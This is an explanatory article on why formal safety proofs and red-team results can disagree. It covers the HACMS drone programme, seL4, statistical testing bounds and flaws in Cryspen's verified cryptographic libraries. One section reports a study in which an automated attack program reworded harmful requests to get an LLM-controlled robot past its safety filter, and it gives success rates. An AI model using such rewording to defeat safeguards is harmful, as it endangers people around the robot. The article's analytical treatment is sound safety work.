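# When Safety Guarantees and Red-Team Results Disagree About the Same System

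## What a safety guarantee claims and what a red team shows

Engineers rely on two kinds of evidence to show that a computer system is safe. A quantitative safety guarantee is a proof, certificate or statistical bound stating that, under listed assumptions, a defined failure cannot happen or happens no more often than a stated rate. Red-teaming is a search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. Stress-testing that searches for the worst case also counts, even if nobody plays the attacker. Developers of cryptographic software, robots and driverless cars use both kinds of evidence, sometimes on the same product.

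A safety guarantee and a red-team result can disagree about the same system. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built a filter for robots that take their plans from a language model. They proved that every plan the filter outputs obeys the safety rules a second language model has written for the scene. When they attacked the filtered robot in simulation, between 2.3% and 5.2% of attempts still produced harmful behaviour, depending on how much access the attacker had. The theorem is correct, but it covers only the written rules, which were sometimes incomplete, for example where a hammer could serve as a weapon.

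### The guarantee as a conditional statement

Every guarantee has the form "if A, then P". P is the property set down in the specification, which states exactly what the system must or must not do. A is the list of assumptions, which are conditions about the system, its users or its surroundings that are accepted without proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, count assumptions about the environment as part of the specification. It helps to keep assumptions and the specification separate because they go wrong in different ways.

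*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) points out that if a system has a sound proof of security, any successful attack must contradict at least one of the proof's hypotheses, so an attacker can use those hypotheses to decide where to look. One example is PKCS#11, an interface for devices that hold cryptographic keys. Such a device encrypts and decrypts messages for its owner but is meant to keep the keys secret. It can also export a key to another device in encrypted form. In a mathematical model that treats encrypted messages and encrypted keys as different types of object, one can prove that no sequence of commands discloses a key. The theorem is true of the model, but in the real device both are just strings of bits. An attacker can therefore export a key, submit the result as an encrypted message, ask the device to decrypt it, and read the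 key.

What a guarantee covers depends on its kind. A proof about a model covers a design, while a proof about a program covers the code, for every input in scope. Even then, the property proved can be narrow. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs about the code library that comes with the programming language Rust. They show that certain classes of undefined behaviour (operations to which the language assigns no meaning, such as reading memory out of bounds) cannot occur in the verified functions. Ruling these out does not establish that a function computes the right answer.

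A certificate for a region of inputs covers even less. For an image classifier, it might state that no change smaller than a given size to a particular photograph will alter its label, and every other photograph needs its own certificate. The remaining kind of guarantee is a statistical bound, which comes from running the system many times and counting failures. It shows only that the failure rate is below a stated level, with a stated degree of confidence.

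The verification boundary separates the parts of a system that a proof covers from the parts that people trust without proof. The trusted base is the hardware, compiler, runtime and proof checker that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running system. The operating-system kernel seL4 has some of the strongest machine-checked proofs. *What the Proofs Assume*, on the seL4 website, lists their assumptions about assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, the hardware, and direct memory access, which lets devices reach memory without going through the processor. It gives the length of the boot code as about 1,200 lines, which a kernel programmer would normally consider part of the kernel.

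### What one failure refutes, and what a clean search supports

A guarantee that a system will never fail in a particular way covers all cases, so a red team can refute it with a single counterexample. One counterexample does not refute a guarantee that the system fails at most once in a hundred uses, because that requires counting failures under the conditions the rate refers to.

A failure in the field does not always refute the proof. If the failing case meets every assumption and violates the specification, the proof or the tools contain a mistake. If the case violates an assumption, or causes a harm that the specification doesn't cover, the theorem still holds even though the system failed.

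A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious flaw exists. If a red team that would find such a flaw nine times in ten finds nothing, the chance drops to about 9%. If the team would find it only one time in ten, the chance is still about 47%. In practice nobody knows these detection rates, so people usually ask what else the same searchers have found instead.

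By that standard, the search by Fonseca and colleagues was strong. They examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers, each with a machine-checked proof that its protocol (the rules by which the servers agree) works correctly. They spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none. The same methods turned up 16 bugs elsewhere in those systems, and they knew from their review of unverified systems that protocol bugs are common there. Their failure to find any protocol bugs is therefore decent evidence that the proofs ruled them out.

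The effort to prove Rust's standard library safe has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability, which *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* credits to the testing that Rust's developers had already done. The proof effort did expose missing safety annotations and wrong results from one family of processor instructions. Testing that thorough can evidently find nearly as much as a proof would, though nobody could have known that it had without the proof.

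### The rule of three

Clean runs do support a number if they are random trials. Let p be the unknown chance of failure in one trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, as Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, explains, one looks for the largest p at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of turning up:

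(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. With 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, because if the true failure rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in twenty. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with zero complications, for samples larger than 30.

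The rule applies only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment. An operating system that is dependable at one site can be troublesome at another, and they knew of no method for using a reliability figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another.

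An adversary breaks this condition on purpose. If one input in a million makes a system fail, 300 random trials will almost certainly produce no failures, but an attacker who has found that input can make the system fail every time. Jaeger and Hardin write that safety engineering mostly deals with the probability of random events, and security with the difficulty of malicious actions. In the robot experiment, the language model without the filter went along with 1.3% of the harmful requests that Ravichandran and colleagues put to it directly, and with 92.3% of those that an automated attack program had reworded. Testing only the direct requests would have given a sound estimate of the first rate but would not have revealed the second.

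The same experiment included a small trial on a physical robot, in which the attack program tried 35 harmful requests against the filter and none succeeded. Applied naively, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 8.6% on the attack's success rate. But the requests were five rewordings each of seven behaviours, hardly the independent draws that the rule assumes. The bound would in any case apply only to that attack program, not to a cleverer attacker whose requests follow a different distribution. The perfect score is also no sign that the physical robot was safer than the simulated one. The same kind of attack succeeded 2.3% of the time in simulation, and at that rate all 35 requests would fail in 44% of trials. The researchers attribute the difference to harder scenarios in simulation.

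### Failure rates too small to test

Some systems need failure rates far below 1%. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, from just one of the many systems on board.

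By the rule of three, supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. That wait would yield only one failure, the least data anyone could work with. They add that testing more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system is rarely affordable.

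Bayesian statistics, which update an observer's prior belief, do not get around this. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. To conclude from a thousand-hour test that the program will probably last a million hours, an observer must have believed something close to that before the test.

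Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if separately written versions of a program can be assumed to fail independently. If three teams each write a version, the three versions vote, and each fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testing each version to one in a million is feasible. But Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everybody. Checking that joint failures are rare enough means testing for as long as before.

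Computers have become so much faster since 1993 that testers can now simulate very long periods of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but still think the paper's basic message is valid. When the volume of testing is no longer the limit, the main doubts are about the test set-up, such as whether the program that judges each output as right or wrong is reliable. They also reject others' reading of their work as setting a fixed limit on how low a failure rate testing can support. That limit depends on the system and on what its owner can spend.

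A proof doesn't require a large number of tests, because it covers every case in scope at once. Confidence in it is limited by the chance that the proof is faulty or an assumption is false. Very little data exists on that chance, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

### Five places where a gap can lie

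When a guarantee and a red-team result disagree, the explanation lies in one or more of five places.

1. The failing part was never covered. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, 11 were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved parts to the network and the disk. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports much the same for CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. None of its known bugs were in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions.

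2. The specification omits the harm. One of the three data-storage systems, IronFleet, had a specification that did not require each request to take effect exactly once, so a duplicated network packet could cause trouble without contradicting the proof. A specification can also be accidentally empty. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes errors of this sort in the specifications of verified code at Amazon Web Services, which a search for vacuous checks brought to light. A vacuous check passes because the situation it tests for can never arise.

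3. An assumption is false in use. The algorithms in another of the three systems, Chapar, assume a reliable network. Its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, and one duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old. (Fonseca and colleagues count this bug among the 11 in unverified code. The categories overlap.)

4. The proof, its checker or its arithmetic is wrong. IronFleet's verification tools had two bugs that could let incorrect programs pass. Contradictions are another danger, since anything at all follows from one. Jaeger and Hardin wrote a specification that requires a number to equal both 0 and 1, and report that most tools for B, the formal method they used, would mark it "100% proven".

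5. The two methods measure different things. An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a given test. A bound on failures per hour describes ordinary use. A system can have a 5% attack success rate and fail once in a million hours of normal running, and both figures can be right.

The bug counts from Fonseca and colleagues are a reason to look at the edges of the proof first. But they come from three research prototypes and exclude bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the proof checker, so faults in those parts could be more common than the counts imply.

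A developer with both kinds of evidence can present them in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones and explains how the evidence supports each one. This lets a reviewer identify defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it.

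## DARPA's verified drone and helicopter under red-team attack

Proofs and red-team results sometimes agree, as they did in HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran until 2017. The programme aimed to build vehicle software without the bugs that hackers usually exploit, and DARPA hired professional penetration testers to check the results by trying to break into the software.

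The aircraft part of the programme used an open-source quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that flies itself but has room for two pilots. All the researchers could work on the quadcopter, but only Boeing's people had access to the helicopter (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). The researchers tried out their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

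Each vehicle ended up with two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors. The mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs extras such as the camera, so an attacker would normally have to get in through it.

### The first attack

Before anyone rewrote the software, the red team had six weeks of access to the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Little Bird's software was compromised within an hour because of configuration and memory errors in third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real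 World*, an article by the developers of seL4, the red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

### What the engineers proved

Cofer and colleagues, who did the re-engineering, built their assurance in four layers.

The top layer is a model of the architecture, which lists the hardware and software components and the connections between them. Each component has a contract stating that if its inputs meet certain conditions, its behaviour will meet certain others. The AGREE tool tries to prove that the components' contracts together imply the contract for the whole vehicle, and produces a counterexample if they don't. On the Little Bird, the engineers used it to check that the helicopter carries out a ground station's commands only if the station holds the right level of control. AGREE assumes that the smallest components meet their contracts, so the engineers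 had to establish this separately, for instance by testing.

A second tool, Resolute, handles claims that are harder to formalise. One such claim is that the vehicle executes only unmodified commands from its ground station. This depends on the encryption being sound and on every command passing through the decryption component before anything acts on it. Resolute checks the second condition by tracing the paths in the model.

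The next layer is the components' code. The engineers rewrote all of the quadcopter's flight control, and the Little Bird's critical control and communication functions, in a language called Ivory. Ivory has no pointer arithmetic, variable-length arrays or memory allocation while the program runs, which rules out most of the ways a C program can corrupt memory. As with the Rust proofs, this does not make a program correct, so it could still steer the aircraft the wrong way.

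The components on the mission computer run on seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system, with full control of the hardware. One proof shows that its roughly 10,000 lines of C behave exactly as specified, and another shows, for some processors, that the compiled program matches the C. A program on seL4 can access an object only if it holds a capability, a token that grants particular rights over that object. Further proofs show that the specification isolates programs from one another, so that no program can gain more authority than the access policy gives it, alter data the policy does not let it alter, or read another program's data without permission.

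Isolating components makes security easier to analyze because engineers can study a diagram of how the components connect rather than all of their code. On the quadcopter's mission computer, the camera software can reach the flight computer only through the component that checks and decrypts messages. If seL4 allows only the connections shown in the diagram, an attacker who controls the camera software still has to get past that component to reach the flight computer.

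The last layer is the build, in which a tool called Trusted Build generated the operating-system configuration and the code connecting the components from the architecture model, so that the running system would have exactly the connections in the model. Most of the tool was unverified, though the team did verify the communication code it used on seL4.

Fisher and colleagues list three properties proved for the quadcopter as it stood after the first phase: its software is memory-safe, it drops any malformed or unauthenticated message, and any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the craft will eventually affect the motors.

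### A red team inside the project

HACMS ran in three 18-month phases. At the end of each phase, the engineers delivered working vehicles, and the red team tested both whether the vehicles still did their job and whether anyone could break into them. The functional tests would therefore have exposed a team that made its drone more secure by removing functions.

The testers had the design documents, the models, the analysis results, the source code and the binaries. Fisher, who started the programme, says in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that they also took part in design meetings. Cofer and colleagues describe them as "friendly adversaries" whose findings fed into the next round of development.

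In the first phase of the programme, the testers had six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, and failed. In the second, they also received root access (full administrator rights) to the partition of the mission computer that ran the camera software on ordinary Linux, so they could install any code there. They still could not escape that partition or disrupt the flight. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application without affecting anything the craft needed to fly.

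The final demonstrations simulated a malicious maintenance worker and a compromised supplier. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while a virus from a USB stick and malicious camera software attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

Over the whole programme, the red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the team reported no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components tested in the last phase, and called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack".

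### How much of the credit belongs to the proofs

The clean result is hard to explain by a lack of skill among the testers, because they had broken into every vehicle at the start, with the same six weeks they later had for the rebuilt ones. In demonstration flights, the attacks that took over the old quadcopter software also failed against the new version.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs. The original quadcopter had an unencrypted radio link, which any competent redesign would have fixed. The engineers also split the mission software into partitions, replaced most of the old code and changed the programming language. To separate these effects, DARPA would have needed another vehicle with the same partitions and encryption on an unverified kernel.

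The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code and the assumptions about hardware. One would expect this pattern if the proofs were preventing defects, and it matches what Fonseca and colleagues found in data-storage systems. The foundation exists to promote seL4, and the accounts of HACMS also come from people who built the vehicles or ran the programme. But the kernel and its proofs are open source, so an outsider who found a defect in the verified code could easily show it.

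### Why the testers' knowledge mattered

An outsider would have spent much of the six weeks learning how the vehicle worked, and might have spent the rest looking for flaws that the proofs had already ruled out. Testers who had read the models and attended the meetings could start with the parts of the system that the proofs did not cover. On the Little Bird these included a networking component in ordinary C and the Linux camera software, which the engineers expected to have vulnerabilities. The seL4 developers write that the exercise served partly to uncover any assumptions they had missed.

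Root access strengthened the test in a different way. Suppose that an outsider has a 20% chance of breaking into the camera software and, once inside, a 50% chance of finding any serious hole in the isolation. The outsider then has a 10% chance of finding an existing hole, while a tester who starts with control of the camera software has a 50% chance. Starting again from even odds that a flaw exists, a failed attack by the outsider lowers the chance only to 47%, while a failed attack by the tester with root access lowers it to 33%. The percentages are invented, but in general a failed attack provides no evidence about a defense the attacker never reached.

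Testers who work this closely with the engineers and sit in design meetings may come to see the system as its designers do, and overlook an attack that an outsider would have tried.

In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to break in. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* quotes the contractor Darren Cofer as saying that visitors could do anything they wanted inside the camera software. None of them took over the quadcopter, which DARPA had disabled for flight. This result adds little to the earlier evidence, because the camera software's containment had already withstood a longer attack by professionals with the source code. How much a failed open challenge shows also depends on how many skilled people tried and for how long.

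### What the guarantee left out

Anyone with a strong enough transmitter can jam a radio link, and no proof about software can prevent that. The engineers therefore promised only that the aircraft would follow a set procedure if it lost contact. The theorem that commands eventually take effect applies only to commands the aircraft receives.

The proofs also don't cover attacks that use stolen credentials. The engineers assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, because they did not want to limit what a military operator could do. An attacker who steals an operator's identity can therefore crash the vehicle without violating any proved property. Cofer and colleagues say there is no straightforward defence against this.

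The Little Bird's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof, because the helicopter's hardware required it. The quadcopter used a verified alternative. The engineers accepted VxWorks on the helicopter because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The flight computer's safety therefore depended heavily on that isolation holding and on nobody finding another way in. The programme's threat model excluded attacks that needed physical access to the hardware.

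The assumptions behind the seL4 proofs apply here too. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that overclocking, radiation or Rowhammer would void the guarantee. Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. According to seL4's list of assumptions, drivers for devices with direct memory access need their own proofs for the kernel's guarantee to carry over. This matters for a Linux partition that runs a camera or a radio, because whoever controls the partition might tell the device to overwrite the kernel. Designers can prevent this with an extra hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach.

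The other known gap is that the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program can sometimes work out another program's secrets from how long operations take. A timing leak would not in itself let the camera software control the aircraft, because the proof that programs can't alter each other's data does not depend on timing. But it could in principle reveal an encryption key, and anyone with the key can send commands that the vehicle will accept as genuine.

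The separate proofs also did not combine into one theorem about the aircraft. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the proved lower layers and the high-level security analysis was still informal. The red team's record is the main evidence for that link.

### The follow-on work in 2025 and 2026

DARPA's current programme in this area, PROVERS, aims to let ordinary product engineers use such tools. One of its teams, led by the aerospace company Collins, is working on RapidEdge, software that lets several drones carry out a mission together. In *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (September 2025), Cofer reported that RapidEdge had run unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4 during a simulated surveillance mission. RapidEdge needs several processor cores, which seL4 did not yet fully support, so the team ran one part on seL4 and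 simulated the rest.

Cofer's presentation lists strong isolation among the benefits, but at this stage isolation protects less than it did on the Little Bird. Boeing's engineers also began by moving the existing software into a virtual machine, which the seL4 developers say adds no security on its own. The benefit comes later, when engineers split the software into parts that cannot harm each other and rewrite the critical ones.

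The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) reports that the team was by then applying its modelling and code-generation tools to RapidEdge and building AI agents to help write models, contracts and code. Collins Aerospace (2026) describes using language models to draft specifications for parsers, the routines that read incoming data, because people can inspect a specification more easily than code.

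The kernel's developers have since extended the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors, but work on timing channels continues. In March 2026 Heiser wrote that the proofs still applied only to a single core, and that he expected verification of the version for mixed-criticality real-time systems to finish in 2027.

DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (June 2025) announced that the US Air Force had chosen the MQ-9 Reaper drone for a trial of DARPA's tools that should take about two years. DARPA is also considering smaller projects on other military systems. Under the plan in DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, a red team would first attack each system, engineers would then apply the formal tools, and a second assessment would measure the difference.

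## Verified cryptographic code with thirteen vulnerabilities

The HACMS testers had the models and the source code, so they knew which parts of each aircraft the proofs covered. Someone who installs a verified software library usually relies on the developer's description. In 2026 a dispute began over the descriptions of two libraries from Cryspen, a French company. One, libcrux, is a collection of cryptographic algorithms written in Rust. The other, hpke-rs, implements a standard for encrypting messages to the holder of a public key. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs.

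Nadim Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs, so his claims need checking. The libraries are open source, which makes that possible, and Cryspen has fixed several of the bugs. The current version of the paper calls the company CE Labs, but Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) describes CE Labs as a spin-off that launched in June 2026, so it was Cryspen that answered the criticism in February.

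### What Cryspen said it had verified

Much of the dispute concerns ML-KEM, an algorithm that lets two parties agree on a secret key and should withstand quantum computers. Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada (2024), in *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust*, announced that they had written it in Rust and formally verified its correctness. Cryspen's website later listed three verified properties for the ML-KEM code in the messaging app Signal, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides strongly with Kobeissi:

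- Panic-freedom: the program never aborts because of a runtime error.
- Functional correctness: it computes what its specification prescribes.
- Secret independence: its branches and memory accesses don't depend on secret values, which blocks some timing attacks.

The last property holds only for the source code. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, warns that an optimizing compiler can put such branches back, and that Cryspen proves nothing about side channels in the compiled program.

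The ML-KEM code has three versions, or backends, of its low-level arithmetic. One is portable, one uses the AVX2 instructions of Intel chips, and one uses the Neon instructions of Arm chips. In the README of version 0.0.3, reproduced in Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), Cryspen claimed proofs for the high-level code and for the portable and AVX2 arithmetic, but not for the Neon arithmetic.

### How Rust code gets into a proof language

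Cryspen writes its proofs in F\*, a language in which a developer states what a function must do and an automatic solver checks that it does. F\* doesn't accept Rust code, so a tool called hax translates the code into F\*. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* describes the translation. First, hax takes the program from the Rust compiler once the compiler has worked out the type of every expression. It then applies 35 transformations that remove features such as mutable variables, references and loops, leaving only pure functions. Finally, it writes those functions in F\*.

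The developer annotates the Rust functions with conditions that must hold on entry and on exit, and hax translates these into statements to prove. It also translates every "+" into an addition that F\* accepts only with a proof that the result cannot overflow.

F\* lets a developer admit a module, which means accepting all its claims without proof. This is useful during development because some proofs take a long time to check. But an admitted module contains the same annotations and lemmas as a proved one, so a reader has to look at the build settings to tell them apart.

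### Bugs in the unproved code

One of the nine bugs in unverified code affected people using Signal. Signal's post-quantum ratchet keeps replacing the keys during a conversation, so that a stolen key exposes only part of it. *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5*, a copy of the ratchet's code on Docs.rs, splits the sender's half of ML-KEM into two calls. The first returns 960 bytes of ciphertext and a 2,080-byte record of the calculation so far. The second takes this record and returns the last 128 bytes of ciphertext.

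Most of the record is two-byte numbers, and a program can store the two bytes in either order. If one piece of code writes 3,328 and another reads its bytes in the opposite order, the result is 13. The libcrux backends handled byte order inconsistently, and a ciphertext computed from scrambled numbers is useless to the recipient. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, a summary of Kobeissi's paper, messages failed to decrypt on several operating systems until a fix arrived.

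The annotations in the ratchet code would not have caught this. They require the record to be 2,080 bytes long, and swapping every pair of bytes doesn't change its length. The accompanying test makes both calls in one run on one machine, so it's poorly suited to finding differences between backends.

The code around libcrux had an earlier byte-order bug in the copy in OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. C helper functions that were supposed to write numbers in a fixed byte order used the machine's own order instead. djm (2024) fixed this in *fix ML-KEM768x25519 KEX on big-endian systems*.

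The most severe bug in hpke-rs caused it to reuse nonces, numbers that must be unique for each message encrypted under the same key. The library derived each nonce from a 32-bit counter that went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. An attacker could then recover plaintext or forge messages, which is why RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the bug 9.3 out of 10. The bug affects only applications that send that many messages in a single session.

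Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) lists this bug among several that formal verification supposedly isn't designed to catch. That seems wrong for the counter. If Cryspen had put this code through hax and checked the result, F\* would have required a proof that the addition could not overflow, and no such proof exists.

Two more of the nine are in ML-DSA, a signature algorithm. Its standard requires the verifier to reject a signature if any number in one part of it exceeds a limit, which is 130,994 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) shows that a doubled term had raised the limit in libcrux to 262,066. The signature format can't encode a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. Honest signers don't produce signatures that exceed the correct limit, but a malicious one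 could create a signature that libcrux accepts and other programs reject.

This check is central to the algorithm. Cryspen had marked 27 ML-DSA modules for formal verification, mostly arithmetic and encoding, but had admitted (accepted without proof) the top-level logic that uses them to sign messages and verify signatures.

### A wrong specification for correct code

The clearest of the four errors in specifications and proofs concerns a rounding step. To save space, ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to a few bits, say d of them, and the recipient scales them back up. The standard defines the scaled-up value of y as 3329·y/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides and drops the remainder:

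⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) points out that Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹ when decompressing a number. The constant 1,664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329. With d = 4, the correct decompression formula turns 1 into 208, but the specification turns it into 312. The specification also turns 0 into 104, when it should stay 0.

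Symbolic Software writes that the two formulas disagree on every input. This is true for most values of d that ML-KEM uses, but when d = 11 they agree on about 69% of inputs, including zero.

The Rust code always used the correct formula, but the specification didn't, so no sound proof could have shown that the two matched. Anyone who had tried to complete and check the proof would have run into the error. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The error lasted from August 2024 because Cryspen's build admitted the module linking the code to the specification, meaning it accepted the module without proof, while a status table in the repository marked that module as verified for correctness. The specification also omitted a conversion step and so added numbers in two incompatible representations,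 an error that survived in the same way.

The third error is a false lemma about a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers. The lemma states that each number fits in a single bit, but 12-bit numbers can be as large as 4,095. Apparently somebody copied it from the 1-bit version of the function. The status table again listed the module as fully verified, but by default the build admitted it without checking it, because checking was too slow. Symbolic Software found no script or automated pipeline that changed the default.

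The fourth is in the definitions that describe AVX2 instructions for the ML-DSA proofs. A function that should multiply x by y multiplies x by x. The real processor instruction multiplies correctly, so no signature came out wrong. The definition was hidden from the solver, which relied on unproved axioms that described the function as ordinary multiplication. Proofs built on these axioms might still reach true conclusions about the hardware, but there is no guarantee, because the axioms contradict the definition.

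According to flyingpenguin, 58.4% of the ML-KEM code had machine-checked proofs, and the Neon backend, which runs on phones, had none. The abstract of *Verification Theatre* contains no such figure, and the percentage depends heavily on what counts as ML-KEM code. The claim about Neon, at least, is consistent with Cryspen's README.

### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of Cryspen's founders, replied on 12 February 2026 that verified software still has bugs, but that they keep appearing in wrappers, platform-specific code and interfaces, while large verified components stay free of them. Reviewers and testers can then concentrate on the unverified code. Bhargavan also says testing is as essential for verified libraries as for any others.

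The main evidence is HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified F\* and add 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, they twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, which makes up just over 1% of the code.

Kobeissi's count partly supports this. Nine of the thirteen problems were in unverified code, including all the ones that could make a running program misbehave. But the two ML-DSA bugs were in the main verification routine, which is neither a wrapper nor platform code. The count also doesn't give failure rates for verified and unverified code, because nobody recorded how hard anyone had searched each part.

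Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software responded by publishing four errors in libcrux's specifications and proofs. None of them made libcrux compute a wrong result, so they don't contradict the statement if "code" means the program that runs. The word "verified" is harder to defend. If it means what the status table listed as verified, the verified part included a false proof. If it means what the build actually verified, the unpacking and encryption modules were not verified, and the table was wrong.

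The same ambiguity affects Kobeissi's count of four errors inside the verification boundary. According to the build settings, nobody was checking the proofs involved in the three ML-KEM errors, so the affected code falls outside the boundary.

Bhargavan also wrote in the reply that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen merges any change. But if the automated runs admitted the slow modules, as Symbolic Software found, those runs did not reverify all the code.

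Independent testing supports Cryspen on the arithmetic. *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* (bshastry, 2026) fed the same generated inputs to libcrux and other ML-KEM libraries about 10 million times and found no disagreements. A follow-up, *cross checking post quantum kem part 3* (bshastry), reports a larger campaign of about 181 million comparisons, but cautions that most of the inputs were undirected and that the count does not measure how much of the C code they exercised.

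### The sequel about hax

*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, April 2026) examines the translator, hax. It presents five small programs, written for the paper, that compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning, yet each has a security gap that the proofs miss or can't rule out.

One gap involves "while" loops. To prove that a loop ends, F\* needs a quantity that decreases on every pass. If the developer doesn't supply one, hax fills in the constant 0, which never decreases, so F\* can prove nothing useful about the loop. ML-DSA signing depends on such a loop to discard candidate signatures that would leak the secret key.

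Another program uses a command that tells F\* to accept a statement as true without proof. The code sets a bit that it should clear, but the developer uses the command to declare the bit clear. F\* can then use this contradiction to prove anything about the rest of the function. This example illustrates the risk of careless or dishonest annotations more than a problem with the translation.

Symbolic Software reports that three of the five programs pass full verification. The other two, which contain the loops, fail because of a solver limitation unrelated to the flaw. Symbolic Software confirms that hax handles bounded loops and ordinary arithmetic correctly, and says the loop default can be fixed with one line. These findings show that the translator belongs in the trusted base, where Bhargavan's reply had already put it, but they don't show a new bug in libcrux.

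### Fixes and later findings

Cryspen merged fixes for both ML-DSA verification bugs on 4 March 2026. Version 0.6.0 of hpke-rs has a 64-bit counter and stops with an error instead of wrapping around. Kobeissi's complaints about Cryspen's conduct took longer to settle. Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) accuses Cryspen of closing the firm's proposed fixes, blocking its account and copying the fixes without credit, though the two March fixes do credit the discoverer. Later in March, according to flyingpenguin, Cryspen filed advisories with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed. Flyingpenguin also quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

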